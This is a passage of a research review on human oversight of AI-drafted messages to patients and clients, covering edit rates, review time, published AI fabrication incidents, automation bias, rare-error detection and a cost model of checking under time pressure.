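At Afshar's site, staff used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. If that figure has the same base as the 17.5% utilisation rate, they substantially changed about 85% of the drafts they used. The logs show that the text changed, but not whether it was wrong before the edit or correct afterwards. A hospital could still easily present the 85% figure as a sign of vigorous review.

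One exchange in Groningen shows why it is hard to tell whether an edit corrected an error. A patient who had caught norovirus was due to send in a stool sample. The draft recommended sending it after three weeks, because the virus can stay in the stool for up to that long. The doctor changed nearly all the wording, and the reply opened with sympathy, advised waiting four weeks, raised the possibility of further tests and ended with good wishes. The longer wait may have corrected a mistake, or the doctor may just like to leave a margin.

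Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues measured edits by counting the words that the draft and the sent message shared. This measure gives more weight to the added sympathy than to the change from three weeks to four, which may have been the only edit that mattered medically. The researchers suggest that the adoption rate and the varied editing point to safe use. Neither measure can establish that, because a reply that shares 86% of its words with the draft can be right or wrong.

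The largest dataset on this question comes from Dartmouth College. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural American health system, from January 2020 to September 2024. Dartmouth's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, could easily mislead readers because it describes the portal as one that uses AI to draft replies, but the researchers say the hospital network was not an early adopter and they could not use their models on live messages. They trained models on about 144,000 of the exchanges and took their test cases from the other 2,000.

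The researchers had one model draft a reply to each test message and a second model compare the draft with a clinician's reply. Suppose the draft has ten sentences and the clinician's reply has five, two of which are already in the draft. The clinician would keep two sentences, delete eight and write three. Precision, the share of the draft worth keeping, is 20%, and recall, the share of the desired reply already written, is 40%. The researchers interpret the harmonic mean of the two, here about 27%, as the reduction in editing that the draft would bring.

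The best commercial system tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra guidance on what clinicians tend to include, scored 26%. That score comes from 100 partly synthetic messages with replies from paid clinicians, so the 146,000 exchanges are little reason to trust it more.

In a more revealing test without AI drafts, three clinicians answered the same 40 messages, and the researchers scored each reply as if it were a draft for one of the others. The average was 24%, so a competent colleague's answer would have needed about as much editing as the best AI draft. Most of those edits probably weren't corrections, since it seems unlikely that the clinicians were constantly making mistakes. They disagreed about how much to say, which instructions to include and whether a backup plan helps patients or burdens them.

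Some of the differences between clinicians and models were more serious. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, compared with 2% of drafts by three small models without special guidance. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for the clinicians. In one case Dartmouth describes, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

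A reviewer could easily approve the dietary advice because nothing in its wording is obviously wrong. To improve it, she would have to think of the question herself. The models compared were small, with seven or eight billion parameters each, and are far weaker than current ones. They also asked more often when given guidance. Still, the example shows why a light edit may be a bad sign for some messages, while a heavy edit to others may only reflect the reviewer's taste.

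Sharma and colleagues sorted the Indian eye surgeons' 142 edits to the AI's answers by type. The results give only a rough idea of how reviewers edit drafts at work, because they come from the controlled experiment rather than live use. The surgeons made 63 deletions of unnecessary detail, 43 additions and 9 changes of wording or structure. Only the other 27 edits, about a fifth, corrected something wrong or ambiguous, but those corrections could matter a good deal. One draft assured patients that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery, and a surgeon changed it to say that one does. Another told patients to fast for six hours when two would do.

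*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians edit AI-drafted visit notes for similarly mixed reasons. They corrected names, doses and test details, and also turned paragraphs into lists and moved a patient's surgical history under its own heading. If a hospital counted all of these edits as overrides, its override rate would be high but only loosely related to errors.

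### Time spent reading and writing

Tai-Seale and colleagues ran the pilot with the best comparison group among those Hu and colleagues reviewed. Twenty-five physicians got AI drafts immediately, 27 got them later and 70 served as controls. Physicians with access to drafts spent significantly longer reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. In the examples given, physicians kept the AI's pleasantries and rewrote much of the substance.

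In the Groningen records, clinicians who kept a good part of the draft took practically the same total time as those who started from a blank page, 153 seconds against 157. They typically took longer to start their reply (53 seconds against 34) but spent less time writing it (74 seconds against 88).

At Stanford, average reading and writing times both rose by a few seconds, which could easily be chance. But among the 73 clinicians who completed surveys before and after the pilot, the average mental load score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100. The pilot had no control group, and people who like a new tool may be more willing to complete surveys about it. Still, editing a draft might well feel easier than writing from scratch, even when it takes as long.

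New York's staff answered faster when they used a draft, with a median of 331 seconds compared with 355 without one, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. But staff chose when to use a draft and may have chosen the easier messages. The system also wrote drafts for every incoming message, including the 80% that never got a reply. The researchers estimate that reading both the patient's message and the draft takes 135% longer than reading the message alone, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

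Reading unused drafts could take as much time as the used ones save. A thousand messages would lead to about 200 replies, of which about 39 would start from a draft if the 19.4% applies to replies. At 24 seconds each, those 39 would save roughly 16 minutes. Glancing at each of the other 961 drafts for one second would use up that time. In the pilot with 323 staff, the saving was 13 seconds per message overall but only 3 seconds for clinicians, who are the most able to spot a medical error.

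Extra reading time isn't necessarily bad for patients, because reading gives the clinician a chance to notice errors. But a long interval in the logs could mean either that the clinician was comparing the draft with the patient's chart or that they had stepped away. The researchers excluded the longest intervals for roughly this reason, with cut-offs ranging from 6 to 50 minutes.

### Errors that courts, readers and colleagues found

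In law, consulting and finance, the public evidence is mostly about mistakes noticed after the work had gone out. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, usually citations to cases that don't exist. It had passed 500 decisions by November 2025 and was still growing. The filings at issue were written for judges rather than clients, and many came from people representing themselves, so no lawyer had reviewed those.

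Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025) examined 114 American cases from the database and found that about nine in ten of the responsible lawyers' firms were solo or small practices. That doesn't prove small firms check less carefully, because they employ a large part of the profession and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each kind of firm submits.

Large firms have had failures too. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a federal case in California, a lawyer used AI tools to write an outline for a brief and sent it to colleagues at the large firm K&L Gates, who worked it into the brief. They were in effect reviewing the outline, but they didn't know that AI had supplied the citations, and nobody at either firm checked them. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities didn't exist. The special master, a lawyer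 whom the court had appointed to handle the dispute, discovered the problem because the argument interested him enough to look up the authorities. In May 2025 he ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

A count of such cases can't provide an error rate, because there is no total for AI-assisted filings and the database can't include invented citations that nobody looked up. The count also favours invented citations over other errors, since opposing lawyers have good reason to check citations and can easily prove that a case doesn't exist. No opposing lawyer checks a letter that gives a client a subtly wrong account of her contract.

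In the best-known consulting case, an outside reader spotted the errors. In 2025 the Australian government published a report by Deloitte, costing about A$440,000, on the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Associated Press reported in October that Deloitte had agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The corrected version disclosed the use of a generative AI system, and the government department said that the recommendations hadn't changed. In 2026 EY, another of the largest firms, withdrew a report after AI errors had got through.

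Both documents were published, so anyone could check them. Most consulting work goes privately to a single client, and if that client finds an invented source, both sides may prefer to settle the matter quietly. The two cases show that large firms with money and reputations at stake can miss fabricated material, but they don't show how often this happens.

Finance has survey evidence instead. In a 2026 survey by Macabacus, 62% of respondents believed that an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker. Macabacus sells tools for checking financial documents, so it benefits if people worry about such errors. The question also doesn't separate errors that reached clients from errors that reached internal decision-makers, who may have caught them before they did any damage.

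Even taken at face value, 62% is a share of people rather than documents. If each person handled 500 AI-assisted documents a year and one in 500 went out with an error, about 63% of them would let at least one error through. A firm might be fairly happy with one in 500. But respondents could report only the errors they had heard about, so their answers leave out any that nobody found.

### Checking notes after a clinician has signed them

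Directly measuring the errors that reviewers miss would require someone else to check a sample of approved messages. No published study appears to have done this for AI-drafted replies to patients or clients. The closest research is on clinical notes, which "AI scribes" draft from a recording of a visit for the doctor to correct and sign. Reviewing these notes is easier in one respect, because the doctor was at the visit and knows what happened.

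Even in workplace studies, researchers have often asked doctors to assess their own notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) describes a pilot in which 31 physicians created 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. They rated 356 of the AI's drafts and judged 94.7% of them free of significant errors. Like the cardiologists' own count of hallucinations, this figure leaves out any errors the doctors missed. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a rollout with the same weakness, since clinicians audited random samples of their own notes.

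Physicians in Taylor's pilot left 143 of 960 notes completely unedited, and the average share of words they changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. It is unclear whether they were right to leave those 143 notes alone. If the notes contained significant errors as often as the rated drafts, about one in 19 went into a patient's record with such an error.

An outside audit doesn't rely on the doctors to notice errors, but the auditors must decide what to count. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, producing 565 notes. A language model searched the notes for possible errors, then the same model and one from a different developer tried to refute each of the more important ones. By this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. In one telephone consultation,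 the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The scribe's note included a physical examination with a description of the rash.

When Fox and colleagues replaced the strict instructions with lenient ones for a sample of the notes, the share of possible errors that the models upheld rose from 9.3% to 79%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A physician co-author agreed with 20 of 21 errors upheld under the strict instructions, but also judged all nine rejected ones in the review to be real errors. Anyone who audits client letters will also have to choose how strict to be, so two firms could report very different error rates for equally good letters.

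No clinician had corrected these drafts, so the 31.3% doesn't measure how many errors remain after signing. Sorin and Klang (2026) argue in *AI Scribe Safety* that errors should be measured at that later stage, because other people and other AI tools copy and summarise signed notes, and a small error can spread through a patient's record. *For the record* cites a roughly similar measurement for dictated text, in which errors in speech-recognition notes fell after people reviewed them.

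The closest equivalent for generative AI is a study of hospital summaries, which doctors write at discharge to describe a patient's stay. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited summaries drafted by either a model or a physician, and senior physicians then rated the edited versions. The residents made over 20% fewer edits to the AI drafts. The edited AI summaries were more complete, but the senior physicians also found more confabulations (statements with no basis in the record) in them. The difference was about one point on a ten-point scale, and most of the confabulations were minor.

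This was an experiment rather than an audit of a working hospital, and its ratings can't be converted into errors per summary. But unlike nearly all the other evidence here, it has the advantage of comparing reviewed AI text with reviewed human text. The senior physicians rated the two sets equal in overall quality, so a hospital that collected only overall scores would have missed the extra confabulations.

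## Why do reviewers miss errors in machine-written text?

Psychologists were studying why people miss machine errors in cockpits and at X-ray screens long before language models could draft letters. They have proposed several explanations, any of which could apply to the adviser who let the wrong surrender charge through. He may have relied on the machine instead of checking, or been thinking about the other replies in the queue. He may have expected no error because errors are rare, judged the 5% by whether it looked about right, or assumed that a well-written draft had correct arithmetic. Or he may have decided that opening the schedule wasn't worth the minute it would take. Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than reviewing drafts, and the explanations overlap, but they imply different outcomes as drafts improve.

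### Leaving it to the machine

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka argued that people use automated advice as a mental shortcut. If a machine is usually right, people can skip the effort of weighing the evidence.

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known test in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research. In the test, 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

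Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it, so the task was easy for people who knew they had to do it themselves. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the screen. That figure has no comparison because the other students received no instructions. The aided group still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events against 84, because the aid was usually right.

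Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) lists the reasons that Skitka and her colleagues suggested: people prefer the option that takes the least thought, work less hard in a group, feel less responsible for a shared task, and defer to a computer as they would to an authority. Students who said they felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, which fits the suggestion about responsibility.

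Blind faith in the aid is a weaker explanation, because the students relied on it even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they guessed that it was right 81–82% of the time, when the actual figure was about 94%.

This explanation predicts that an adviser who would have found the 6% charge when writing his own letter will approve a draft that says 5%. It also predicts that he will be more lenient with a machine's draft than with an identical one from a colleague. Among the Greek teachers, this held only for marks that were too harsh.

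Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered a broader account in 2010, based on studies from aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises their account as explaining both complacency and automation bias by where people direct their attention. A person with several tasks gives less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling. An adviser with forty replies waiting should therefore miss more errors than the same adviser with one.

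Skitka's results only partly support this. If the aid had freed the students' attention for the joystick task, they should have followed the target better than the unaided group, but the groups did not differ significantly. Inattention also doesn't seem to explain all the errors in the experiment on emissions tables. Beck and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. If most mistakes came from skimming, the tables they got wrong should have taken less time. Many participants probably looked carefully enough but didn't know the rule that made the figure wrong.

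### Errors that rarely turn up

People also miss things more often when those things are rare, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search images somewhat like those on an airport baggage scanner. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the effect also holds for reviewing drafts, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors when 2% of drafts are flawed than when half are, even if the errors are equally hard to spot.

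Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, discuss three possible reasons people miss targets more often when they are rare. People may stop searching sooner, demand more evidence before calling something a target, or look less towards the features that targets have. An adviser might similarly stop reading after the second paragraph, notice an odd charge but assume there is a reason for it, or not look twice at percentages.

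Hasty responses may partly explain the effect. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people look for tools among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and food. As the share of images with a tool fell from 50% to 10% and then 2%, the miss rate rose from 10% to 19% and then 31%. But half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and their miss rates were only 4%, 10% and 10%. They had often seen the tool just as they pressed the button for "absent".

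Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect explained misses in radiology, where a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Participants in their experiment made 1,400 decisions in about 80 minutes. The pace of reviewing a client letter is closer to the radiologist's.

Later evidence from professionals is mixed. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe tested breast cancer screeners. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the screeners missed 30% of cancers in their normal clinical work but 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect, even among novices, though its task may have been too easy to show one.

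Knowing the true rate doesn't remove the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students knew that 10% of the blood cells they saw were cancerous. On average, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. A majority vote among seven students missed even more, because a vote amplifies a mistake that most voters make.

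The rarity of a particular kind of error may matter as well as the overall error rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An adviser who corrects a wrong figure every day could therefore still be poor at noticing an invented contract clause if he has seen only one in his career.

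These tasks all involve images, whereas a reviewer reads text. The closest evidence from text comes from a simulated office inbox, where malicious emails were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of messages than when they were more common. Both the inbox user and the reviewer have to find a rare problem among ordinary messages, although a malicious email differs from a wrong surrender charge.

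### Starting from a finished page

A reviewer sees the machine's answer before forming their own, and is likely to anchor on it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. People started from an irrelevant number and adjusted too little.

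The 5% in the annuity letter is a much more plausible anchor. An adviser who had to fill in the charge would look it up, but one who sees 5% already written may only consider whether it sounds right. Anchoring would also lead reviewers who spot a problem to correct too little, for instance by softening a recommendation they would never have made themselves.

Recent evidence suggests that seeing a language model's wrong answer doesn't always make people less accurate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, with or without seeing its two most likely answers. Seeing them raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance. Strong anchoring would have lowered it. But people in the study could compare two answers,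 and the second may sometimes have been correct, while a draft letter gives the reviewer only one.

Good prose may add to the effect. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read, and people were more likely to judge the easily read ones true. Psychologists call this ease of processing "fluency". If well-written text has a similar effect, reviewers should miss the 5% charge more often in a polished letter than in a clumsy one. A careless junior's letter often looks careless, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong.

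The higher clarity scores that AI earned for the consultants' wrong recommendations fit this explanation, but those graders weren't trying to catch errors.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) comes closer to testing people as checkers. In its user studies, people reviewed the work of an AI agent that used a computer to answer questions. They found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions when a new display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The display changed both the information shown and its clarity, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of fluency. It does show that a clearer presentation can make checkers more confident without making them more accurate.

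### Is the check worth the trouble?

The explanations so far treat a missed error as a failure of perception or judgement. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people also choose whether to check, by weighing the effort against what they expect to gain. When people in their study solved mazes with a simulated AI, their reliance on its wrong answers depended on how hard the task was, how hard the AI's explanation was to check, and how much money was at stake.

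Dell'Acqua, who also led the experiment with consultants, turns a similar idea into a formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A worker either follows the machine or gives up some value, C, to find the right answer for certain. If a correct decision is worth 1, checking yields 1 − C, and following the machine yields, on average, the probability that it is right. The worker therefore checks only when the chance that the machine is wrong is greater than C.

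Suppose an adviser weighs the effort of checking a draft at 5% of what a correct letter is worth to him. If all drafts look equally trustworthy, he checks every one when 10% are flawed and none when 2% are. His skill hasn't changed and his choice is sensible by his own priorities, but the client, whom an error harms most, might prefer that he checked. In Dell'Acqua's version, the strength of the machine's evidence varies from case to case, so the worker gradually checks fewer cases as the machine improves.

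The effect of the extra typing in Beck's experiment gives this explanation some support. But the explanation also predicts that paying for accuracy should help, and the small bonus in that experiment didn't. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people got better at spotting rare targets when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. People probably weigh effort against reward to some extent, but not as precisely as the model assumes.

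### Why a missing warning is hard to see

Omissions, such as a missing tax warning, are harder for an adviser to catch than false statements because nothing on the page points to them. The adviser has to work out the complete answer independently to see what the draft left out.

Checking for omissions takes nearly as much work as writing the letter, because the reviewer has to do much of the work that the draft was supposed to save. Anchoring probably makes omissions harder to notice, because the reviewer starts from the topics already in the draft.

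Current models can leave out caution that a client needs. Okumura tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, on six business scenarios in which the data showed a correlation but couldn't establish causation. Each model kept its caution about causation in 91.7% to 100% of answers to academic questions, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% of answers to requests for practical advice. A one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caution in 71.4% to 100% of cases. Without that caution, a reviewer would see sensible, confident advice with no obvious error.

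The argument that people miss more omissions than false statements is stronger than the evidence for it. Physicians in Biro's study caught both at about the same rate, and students in Skitka's study missed 41% of the events their automated aid didn't announce but followed 65% of its wrong instructions. However, in Skitka's simulator a gauge moved into the red even when the aid gave no alert, and a letter has nothing similar to show a reviewer that something is missing.

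In a second experiment, Skitka taught some students about both kinds of error and how to prevent them. These students followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they missed no fewer of the unannounced events. This may mean that people can learn to check a machine's output more easily than to notice what is missing from it.

### Do better drafts let more errors through?

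Several of these explanations imply that as drafts improve, reviewers will see fewer errors, expect fewer and check less. Each remaining error may then be more likely to reach a client, and some people conclude that better drafts could make the letters a firm sends worse.

More accurate drafts can reduce the share of letters sent with an error even if reviewers catch a smaller proportion of the flawed drafts. That share is q × (1 − d), where q is the proportion of drafts that contain an error and d is the proportion of those that reviewers catch. If q falls from 10% to 2% and d falls from 70% to 40%, each flawed draft is twice as likely to get through, but the share of letters sent with an error falls from 3% to 1.2%.

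| Flawed drafts (q) | Errors caught (d) | Letters sent with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 3% |
| 8% | 40% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 40% | 3% |
| 2% | 40% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 0% | 2% |

Clients are worse off in the second row, where drafts improve slightly while reviewers become much less vigilant. But once the draft error rate is below the old escape rate of 3%, fewer flawed letters would go out than before even if reviewers stopped reading altogether.

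The search experiments show the same pattern. Wolfe's participants overlooked a target in 3.5% of all images when half the images contained one, and in 0.3% when 1% did. For Fleck and Mitroff's participants who couldn't correct themselves, the figure fell from 5% to 1.9% and then 0.6% as targets became rarer. The share of targets they missed tripled, but the overall figure fell because targets became 25 times rarer.

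Dell'Acqua set out to show that the stronger version can happen. In his model, a worker with a useless machine checks everything and is always right, while a worker with a perfect machine doesn't need to check. With any machine in between, the worker sometimes trusts it when it is wrong, so the pair does worse than at either extreme. This result depends heavily on the assumption that checking always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua notes that if people can be wrong even after making an effort, accuracy may still dip at first as the machine improves, but it ends up higher with a very good machine than with a useless one.

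He then tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications on the applicant's mathematical ability. Recruiters told they had a better AI spent less time on each application, followed the AI more readily and were less accurate than those with a worse one.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues that the results of a study of recruiters are weak evidence for using less accurate AI. By his reading, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and 74.4% with one that was right 85% of the time. The two AI groups differed by only one point, and the descriptions they read also differed in wording, so the stated accuracy may not have caused the difference.

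Collins points out that recruiters with the better AI would have scored about 85% by accepting all its recommendations. They scored 74.4%, so they must have rejected at least one in eight of its correct ones. He seems right that deferring too much was not their main problem. But the result doesn't show that people should accept client letters unread. The recruiters had little private information to add, whereas an adviser may know that a client's husband is ill when the file doesn't mention it.

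The detection rate can also fall even when reviewers are just as careful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 letters are flawed, 80 with garbled numbers and 20 with breaches of a rule that the reviewer doesn't know well. If reviewers catch 82% of the garbled numbers and 31% of the breaches, the rates in Beck's experiment, they catch about 72 of the 100 flawed letters. The firm then improves its drafting system, which leaves only 4 letters with garbled numbers but 16 with rule breaches. At the same rates, reviewers now catch about 8 of the 20, or 41%. A manager who saw detection fall from 72% to 41% might blame complacency, although it fell because most of the remaining errors were the harder kind.

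If the remaining errors are the more harmful ones, counting them would overstate the improvement. Cheaper drafting may also lead a firm to send more letters. At an escape rate of 1.2%, it would need to send two and a half times as many to produce as many flawed letters as it did at 3%. The paradox therefore probably holds for each error, but it holds for the total only under fairly special conditions.

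### Telling the explanations apart

All of the explanations could account for an adviser sending the wrong charge. They differ more on what he did beforehand, some of which a firm could record. If he never opened the schedule, he may have been distracted, relied on the machine or decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. If he opened it, looked at the right row and still sent 5%, the effort of checking can't be the reason, because he had already made it. He either trusted the draft over the schedule or looked at the 6% without taking it in.

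An experiment could also put the relevant row of the schedule beside the draft, so that advisers can check the figure at a glance. Detection should rise sharply if the effort of checking is the main obstacle, and less if advisers see no reason to doubt the figure.

To separate deference from anchoring, researchers could ask three groups of advisers to answer the same client. The first would write from scratch, the second would review a draft labelled as a colleague's, and the third would review the same draft labelled as an AI's. A difference between the first two groups would show the effect of having any draft, and a difference between the last two would show the extra deference to machines. A clumsily worded version with the same facts would test the effect of fluency.

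Expectations are harder to isolate. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform in which 20% of the unlabelled blood cell images were cancerous in every condition. They varied only the images on which workers got feedback, making either 20% or 50% of them cancerous. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images were cancerous. The true rate hadn't changed, so part of the low-prevalence effect must come from what people have recently experienced. But somebody deliberately weighing the effort of checking against the harm of a missed error would also check more after seeing more errors. Such weighing would be a poor explanation if reviewers knew the true error rate and the share of practice letters with errors still changed how many errors they caught.

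An email system that holds each approved letter for ten minutes would give advisers a simple version of Fleck and Mitroff's correction key. If advisers often recalled flawed letters in that time, many of their misses would come from approving letters too hastily, but if they almost never did, they probably hadn't noticed the errors.

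## What does time pressure do to review?

An adviser with forty replies waiting will probably spend less time on each, and a shorter check should find fewer errors. Experiments with time limits partly support this. People in a hurry tend to follow machine advice more closely when they see it from the start, as they do with a draft letter. Their average accuracy may fall only slightly, though, because most of the advice is right. Most of these experiments put a deadline on a single item, whereas office reviewers are more likely to face a long queue or be tired at the end of a shift.

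### What a minute of checking is worth

In 1946 the mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out a formula for the US Navy that gives the chance of finding a target in a given search time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies it to the review of AI drafts. If finding an error takes κ (kappa) minutes on average, a reviewer who checks for V minutes finds it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ).

Suppose an error in a client letter takes two minutes to find on average, and 10% of drafts contain one. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each draft catches 86% of the errors, so 1.4% of letters go out flawed. If he spends one minute, he catches 39%, and 6.1% go out flawed. Each additional minute catches fewer errors, with 24% found in the second, 14% in the third and 9% in the fourth. Over forty letters, spending one minute on each instead of four saves two hours and lets through about two more flawed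 letters.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a flawed letter does. Let c be the harm from an error that reaches the client and R the effort of repairing one before the letter goes out, both measured in minutes of work. At the start of a check, each minute has a chance of about q/κ of finding an error, where q is the share of drafts with an error, and each error found saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if q is above κ/(c − R), the break-even error rate.

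Say a repair takes 5 minutes and an escaped error costs 205 minutes of phone calls, corrections and apologies. The break-even rate is then 2/200, or 1%. With 10% of drafts flawed, the cheapest policy overall is to check each one for 4.6 minutes:

| Minutes of checking | Errors caught | Letters sent with an error | Total minutes per letter, including repairs and later costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 20.5 |
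| 1 | 39% | 6.1% | 13.6 |
| 2 | 63% | 3.7% | 9.9 |
| 4 | 86% | 1.4% | 7.2 |
| 4.6 | 90% | 1.0% | 7.1 |
| 8 | 98% | 0.2% | 8.9 |

A firm that allows one minute to review each letter therefore nearly doubles its total cost, although its records will show less time spent on review. The later costs fall on whoever answers the complaints.

The model also implies that, until the error rate falls below the break-even rate, a reviewer who weighs the costs correctly will respond to better drafts by spending less time checking, and the share of flawed letters sent out will stay the same. If the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the best checking time drops from 4.6 minutes to 3.2, and at 2% it is 1.4 minutes. At all three error rates, 1% of letters go out flawed. Lijo notes that this exact result depends on the formula, and that the share of flawed letters changes somewhat under other patterns of search.

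The formula assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find the error. That is reasonable for a wrong surrender charge, but an adviser who has never heard of the 10% tax on early withdrawals won't notice that a warning about it is missing, however long he looks. A deadline makes little difference to whether reviewers catch errors they don't know enough to recognize.

### Trusting the drafter too much

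Even without a deadline, a reviewer can cut his checking short because he believes the drafts are better than they are. If the adviser thinks 2.5% of drafts are flawed when the true figure is 10%, he will check each letter for 1.8 minutes instead of 4.6, and 4% of letters will go out with an error instead of 1%. He saves about three minutes a letter but causes about six minutes of later work. The exact figures depend on the formula, but Lijo proves that over-trust never makes a reviewer slower or more accurate, whatever the pattern of search. It usually makes him faster and less accurate.

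Too much suspicion does less harm than too little. An adviser who puts the error rate at 40% spends more than seven minutes checking each letter but also lets fewer errors through, so the net loss is only about 1.3 minutes a letter.

Lijo tested the idea with AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about human reviewers. Each reviewer, a copy of Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked a short brief containing nine figures from three companies' financial filings and could look up one line of a filing at a time. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes of lost time and each missed error as 10 hours, which made a full check worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were flawed.

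In the main comparison, 30% of the 40 drafts contained a planted wrong figure. Model reviewers that were given the true rate caught every one. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, 29 of the 40 reviews involved no lookups, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of drafts. According to the time values in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes a draft but lost 135 minutes. The reviewers corrected the figure whenever they looked up a line that exposed it, so the whole difference came from skipped lookups. Telling them to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the 3% rate was unverified but still checked nothing.

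In another part of the experiment, which more closely resembles a time limit, Lijo fixed the number of lookups and gave the reviewers 25 flawed drafts at each level. They caught no errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The early lookups helped most, as the formula predicts. But when the reviewers could choose how many lookups to make, 96% looked up either nothing or everything, whereas the model predicts that checking shrinks gradually as drafts improve. Human reviewers don't get a price list, so there is even less reason to expect them to follow the formula closely.

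### People working against a countdown

No published experiment appears to have tested human reviewers of AI-drafted client letters under a time limit. In the closest experiments, people answer a question with a machine's advice shown beside it.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023), 316 online participants solved puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens using rules shown on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, and otherwise a second-best or wrong one. Some participants saw a timer suggesting that they spend no more than 60 seconds on each puzzle. When the recommendation appeared together with the puzzle, participants accepted 41% of the flawed recommendations without a timer and 59% with one. The average time per puzzle fell from 76 seconds to 41.

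Yet the timed group's accuracy score was only slightly lower, at 0.74 against 0.77. Among people without AI, the timer was associated with a much bigger drop, from 0.66 to 0.51. If the AI is usually right, following it more often is a fairly good strategy for someone in a hurry. A firm that tracked only the average quality of its letters might therefore see little harm from rushing its advisers, even while they accepted many more of the flawed drafts.

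Participants also faced no penalty for running over the timer, so an unenforced target for handling time on an adviser's screen might have a similar effect.

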